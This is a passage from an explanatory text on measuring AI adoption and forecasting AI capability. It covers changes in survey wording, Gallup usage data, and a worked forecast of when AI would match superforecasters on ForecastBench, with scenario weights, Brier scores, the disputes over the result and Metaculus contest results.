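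A change in a survey's wording can also look like a change in adoption. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo seemed to show AI use at large companies slipping from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. In November 2025, the Census Bureau had changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function. By February 2026, the reported share of large companies using AI was about 30%. Much of that jump must come from the new wording, since Allen found that the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled when the question changed. But the wording stayed the same as the share rose further, to almost 41% in October, so the apparent plateau of 2025 did not last.

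The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence", explaining that this was formerly called AI. The newest figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Firms' plans can be used to check how far adoption has gone without relying on a curve. According to Lichtenberg, 25% of firms now use AI, 2.3 points more than firms predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% expect to use it six months from now. The Census Bureau asks all businesses about their plans, including those that already use AI, so firms are probably predicting a rise of about three points, not the doubling implied by the article's phrase "another 28.2%".

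Adoption can also be measured by payments. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. The figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives Ramp's result as 55.9%, but only for businesses in Ramp's own data. Benaich also notes that a firm can pay for a tool its staff rarely open, or use a free one that payment data would miss.

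### From occasional to daily use

Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. The figures below come from Andy Kemp's reports *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page:

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
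| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Adoption seems to have passed the halfway mark and to be slowing if judged only by occasional use, which rose five points in the first half of the year and three in the second. Daily use is less than a third as common but grew by 60% in a year.

Even for daily use, these readings say little about the ceiling. Logistic curves with three different ceilings can pass through both the first and last readings, and all three come within a point of the readings in between:

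| Assumed ceiling for daily use | Share of the ceiling reached by August 2026 | Daily use in August 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of employees | 53% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% | 38% |
| 100% | 16% | 49% |

Looking at industries separately gives better evidence. Gallup found daily AI use of 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. A ceiling of 30% is already too low for technology workers. It could still be right for the whole workforce if most people in the other industries never have much use for AI.

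People can also use AI every day without it replacing much of their work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults. Of those with jobs, 45% used AI for work at least once a month, but only 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If adoption means saving a full working day each week, it is still at an early stage. The time savings are workers' own estimates, which can be very wrong, as they were for the programmers METR studied.

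Announced layoffs are a poor measure of how much work AI has replaced. According to Lichtenberg, employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, a fall of 97%, although more businesses were using AI by then. The count depends on which reasons companies choose to give, and it misses jobs they leave unfilled.

### What adoption says about skill

A firm may sensibly adopt a system that is worse than its professionals. In the earlier example of contract translation, errors cost an average of $50 per contract with a human translator and $200 with a machine. If the translator charges $600 per contract and the machine costs $20, the firm saves $430 per contract by using the machine. Adoption would rise quickly, but it would be wrong to take that as a sign of parity.

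A firm may also leave a better system unused. Suppose a system translates more accurately than people and would save a firm $130 per contract, but new software, training and insurance would cost $50,000. A firm with 100 contracts a year would need almost four years to recover the money, and it might prefer to wait for something cheaper.

Wide adoption also doesn't show that a system is having much effect. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

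Adoption is better evidence of skill when price can't explain it and the users can judge the results. Suppose law firms have translators check every contract translated by AI, then gradually stop because the translators find nothing worth correcting. If clients' complaints and later disputes don't increase, the AI is probably good enough for those contracts. Firms that drop the checks to save money would produce the same adoption curve, so a forecaster has to find out why firms stopped checking.

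## A forecast worked through: when AI would match expert forecasters

Forecasting is a professional skill that suits a complete example because the questions in a forecasting test eventually get answers. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected when AI would match superforecasters on a public test. In July 2026 it reported that AI had probably done so, but a company that sells superforecasters' work disputed the finding.

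### ForecastBench and the Brier score

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems only on questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program generates its dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, such as the number of riots in the Philippines. AI systems receive new questions every two weeks, but superforecasters answered only one set of 200, in July 2024. They clearly beat every model, and the best models at the time did only about as well as the median member of the public.

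ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome used in the earlier example of hospital patients, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

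Raw scores are comparable only when everyone answers the same questions, because low scores are easier to get on easy questions. Newer models never answered the superforecasters' questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's score from the forecaster's. If the market price implies 80%, a forecaster gives 90% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04, or −0.03. On dataset questions, the institute uses a statistical model to estimate difficulty from how different forecasters did. It then adds back an average difficulty to return the scores to the usual range, and gives the two kinds of question equal weight.

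### One gap and several dates

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported the scores for October 2025. Superforecasters had 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. For comparison, someone who is always 91% sure and right 91% of the time scores about 0.08, and someone for whom both figures are 89% scores about 0.10. The leading models had been improving by 0.016 a year, so the time to parity is:

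0.020 / 0.016 = 1.25 years

That calculation doesn't give a date until the forecaster decides where to start counting:

| Start | Parity |
|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4.5, February 2025 | May 2026 |
| Publication of the scores, October 2025 | January 2027 |
| A straight line fitted to successive leading models | November 2026 |

Counting from the release assumes that GPT-4.5's score was exactly typical of the best that developers could do in February 2025, while counting from October assumes no improvement in the eight months since. The published projection of November 2026 used the third method, a fitted line. At 0.016 a year, that line would have been at 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was about half a year ahead of the trend. The fitted line is the safest of the three because it depends least on chance in one model's score.

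Its 95% interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028. That range accounts for uncertainty about where the line lies, but not for the possibility that progress stops following a line.

Bastani and colleagues also fitted separate lines for the two question types, which reached parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and in March 2026 for market questions. The overall date is later than both, even though the overall score is the average of the two, probably because different models led on each type. OpenAI's o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, while overall parity requires one system that is good at both.

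### What else a forecaster knew in October 2025

The forecast needs a checkable statement, with the test, the human group and the date all fixed:

> By 31 December 2026, at least one AI system on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard will score at least as well overall as the superforecasters' median forecast.

The tournament leaderboard allows web search and other tools. A separate baseline leaderboard tests models without them.

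The limit on how accurate forecasts can be couldn't prevent AI from matching superforecasters, because they had already scored 0.081. It matters more for how far AI could surpass them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes an argument by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that chance limits how well anyone can forecast political events, and that trained people are already close to that limit. If they are right, AI could match the best forecasters but not beat them by much.

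The causes of improvement looked likely to last another year. The models on the leaderboard had been tested with simple prompts and no access to news, so search tools were an obvious source of further gains. The institute had just opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams, who could combine several models or train them for the task. It was also about to add GPT-5, which was not yet listed because new models are added only after 50 days.

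But some of the past gains were less impressive than they looked, because the prompts for market questions included the market's own forecast and several models copied it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market's. Copying can bring a model up to the level of the market but no further. On the baseline leaderboard, where models didn't see the market's forecasts, scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year instead of 0.015, but those models started from much further behind.

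Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, had said on a podcast that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Silver's estimate implies almost no chance of parity by the end of 2026. Cowen's implies about a one in four chance, counting from October 2025 and treating every date in his range as equally likely. Both were talking about forecasting in general, which is harder to match than one median on one benchmark, but their disagreement is still a reason to give some weight to slower progress.

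### Combining the scenarios

A forecaster can turn this evidence into one probability by listing scenarios for the trend, giving each a weight, and estimating the chance of parity within each. The weights below are an illustration, and someone else could reasonably choose others:

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of parity by the end of 2026 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 60% | 55% | 33% |
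| The pace halves | 25% | 15% | 3.75% |
| Progress stalls | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | About 37% |

The chances within the scenarios come roughly from the published interval, which is 25 months wide. If the possible dates form a bell curve around mid-November 2026, their standard deviation is about 6.4 months, and the line has a 59% chance of reaching parity by the end of 2026. That chance drops to about 50% if the new model must come out by 11 November to complete its 50-day wait. The 55% figure is a compromise between the two.

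At half the pace, the fitted line reaches parity in late December 2027. A given error in the scores also shifts the date by twice as many months, so the standard deviation doubles to almost 13 months. The chance of parity by the end of 2026 is then about 17%, because that is a little under one standard deviation before the projected date. If progress stalls, the chance is slightly above zero, because a system could still come out ahead by luck.

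Changing the weights moves the answer a long way:

| Continues / halves / stalls | Parity by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 46% |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 37% |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 27% |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 17% |

Each percentage point moved from "continues" to "stalls" lowers the total by 0.55 points. No weighting of these three scenarios can produce a probability above 55%, which should make a forecaster suspicious that the list is missing a scenario in which progress speeds up. If 15 of the 60 points go to a faster trend with a 90% chance of parity in time, the answer rises to 42%.

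### July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system was now the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

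The announcement came four months before the projected date and well inside the interval. But the systems that caught up differed from those the line had tracked. In October 2025 the line covered models with simple prompts and no news, while Cassi's system searches the web and combines several models. The projection came close partly because a new source of gains arrived. A forecaster could have anticipated it by looking at what causes improvement, but not from the line's slope alone.

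Other forecasts were more cautious. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the median forecasts from a survey the institute published in February 2026. Superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, other experts by 2030 and the public by 2033.

The checkable statement above was not clearly true in July. It requires a score at least as good as the superforecasters', which is a stronger result than a statistical tie. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' median was in the top row of the table the institute posted with its announcement. By then, a forecast of "no significant difference" had come true, but one of "an equal or better score" was still open.

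### The objections to the comparison

Eight days later, Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute had already listed this problem among its caveats, and added that the statistical method it used to link the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time.

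The superforecasters' adjusted score seems to hold up reasonably well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed more than 400,000 forecasts on market questions to check whether the superforecasters had happened to get a favourable mix of questions. Correcting for this changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006. The result doesn't show how well they would do today, when many of them use AI for research.

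Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although trials have shown that teams do better. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people answered each question, while its own clients usually get 16 or more. These are fair complaints if the claim is about superforecasters at their best. But the humans also had an advantage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October projection pointed out that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. That advantage is smaller against Cassi's system, which pools several models.

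The copying of market prices is the objection that outsiders can check most easily. Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting or just repeating the market. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted scores to a scale on which always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dominus calculated what a pure copier would get on market questions in August:

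| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price shown in the question | 70.9 |
| Submitting the newer price from the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were shown, so most systems would have done better by copying it exactly. Cassi's lead can't come from copying alone, because Cassi scored better than even the newer price. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". After a correction for running 527 tests, though, neither Cassi nor the superforecasters demonstrably beat the market.

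When so many systems are tested, some will also look good by luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment notes that three of the four had slipped back by mid-April.

### Why a tie is not proof of equality

The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equal, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for xAI's two submissions were 0.16 and 0.15, and the p-value for Google DeepMind's was 0.14. None of these is small enough to reject equality, but a test with little data rarely rejects equality even when there is a real difference, which was also the weakness of the 2018 claim about machine translation.

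The market questions provide little data, because only 57 of those the superforecasters answered had been resolved by August. Dominus gives the superforecasters' adjusted score as −0.0173, with a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016, and Cassi's as −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. If the errors are independent, Cassi's lead is 0.005, plus or minus 0.024. Cassi could therefore be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse, and the overall gap in October 2025 was 0.020.

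To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none, then show that the whole interval falls within that margin. With a margin of 0.005, the interval above would have to shrink almost fivefold. Because uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of questions, superforecasters would have to answer around 1,300 resolved market questions instead of 57, and the AI would need a similar increase. Both numbers would be lower if the two sides answered the same questions, because the difficulty of each question would then largely cancel out.

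The institute gave similar caveats, writing that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but had published no results from it by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the old flaws unless the superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts.

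### Metaculus's contests

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a competition that avoids several of these problems. Professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. Metaculus picks a team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so it can't select the ones that were lucky against the professionals.

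The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15. Zero means a tie. The results up to spring 2026 come from *FutureEval Spring Results*, and Wilson reports the summer figure:

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
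|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

A straight line through the first four scores falls by 3.5 points a quarter, so it predicts that bots would score about −30 in spring 2026 and never catch up. The four scores were too noisy to establish that decline, but a forecast of no change would also have failed, since their average was about −14. So in 2025, ForecastBench's trend line was heading for parity in late 2026, while Metaculus's line for the same skill was moving away from parity.

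The change seems to have come from the software around the models as well as the models. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that used a single prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of that kind came 18th out of 173, behind systems that ran longer research processes. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a clear shift since autumn 2025 in how well models use such software. The gap also appears in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's best simple bot came 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions in the spring cup, while a bot from the company Preseen came third overall.

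The spring contest is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench. Its whole interval lies within five points of zero, so even at the worst end of that range the bots gave the actual outcomes about 95% of the probability the professionals did. Someone who had set a margin of five points in advance could have called the teams equal. The summer score is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, and the change between the two contests was not significant. Individual professionals kept an edge, but it shrank. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

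Both contests covered only questions that resolve within a few months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But he reports that experts still thought it worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A forecast about AI advising governments would need a test on conditional questions.

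### Scoring the forecast

If the July announcement counts as parity, the 37% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.37 − 1)², or 0.40, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. If the stricter wording applies and no system has an equal or better overall score by 31 December, the same forecast gets 0.14. The wording alone changes the score by 0.26, so the forecaster has to settle the wording before anyone knows the result.

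A forecast of a date contains more information than one probability, so it is better to score it at several deadlines. The table counts July 2026 as the date of parity and includes an imaginary forecaster who agreed with Silver and put the chance at 1% each time:

| Deadline | Had it happened? | Fitted line alone | Three scenarios | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | No | 24% | 16% | 1% |
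| 31 December 2026 | Yes | 59% | 37% | 1% |
| 31 December 2027 | Yes | 98% | 71% | 1% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

The fitted line did best, but all three rows depend on a single date, so they amount to one test. The outcome had a 59% chance under the line and a 37% chance under the scenarios. That is a ratio of only 1.6, so the outcome is weak evidence that giving weight to a slowdown was a mistake. It is stronger evidence against the 1% forecast, because it was 37 times as probable under the scenarios. Only a record of many forecasts on unrelated questions can show whether someone gives too much or too little weight to trends.

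The scoring rules should also be saved with the forecast. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts had been fixed for two years. Dominus explains that the scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and that newer questions were harder. A forecast that AI would "reach 80" would have become harder to fulfil for reasons unrelated to skill. Comparing the AI with the superforecasters on the same day avoids most of this problem.

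### Revising it

New evidence should change the weights according to how well each scenario predicted it. By the end of May 2026, AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions. The published projection for those questions was June 2026, so a continuing trend gave this about a 45% chance of happening by then. The same calculation gives about 15% at half the pace, and a stall might allow 1%. Multiplying each weight by its chance and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives:

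| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of the evidence | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 60% | 45% | 87% |
| The pace halves | 25% | 15% | 12% |
| Progress stalls | 15% | 1% | Under 1% |

The new weights raise the chance of parity by the end of 2026 from 37% to about 50%. The chances within each scenario may need revising too, but not because of the same news, since that would count it twice.

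A lack of news is also evidence. On the fitted line alone, parity had a 41% chance of arriving by the end of September 2026 and a 59% chance by the end of December. If September had ended without it, the chance of parity by the end of December would have fallen to (59 − 41) / (100 − 41), or 31%. A forecaster who stayed at 59% because nothing had happened would have ignored almost a year of evidence.

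Forecasters should record each revision with its date and reason, and keep the old figures. Averaging the score over every day the question was open then rewards people who change their minds early. Someone who said 37% from early October 2025 and 50% from the end of May would have an average score of 0.37 up to the July announcement, only slightly better than the 0.40 for never revising.
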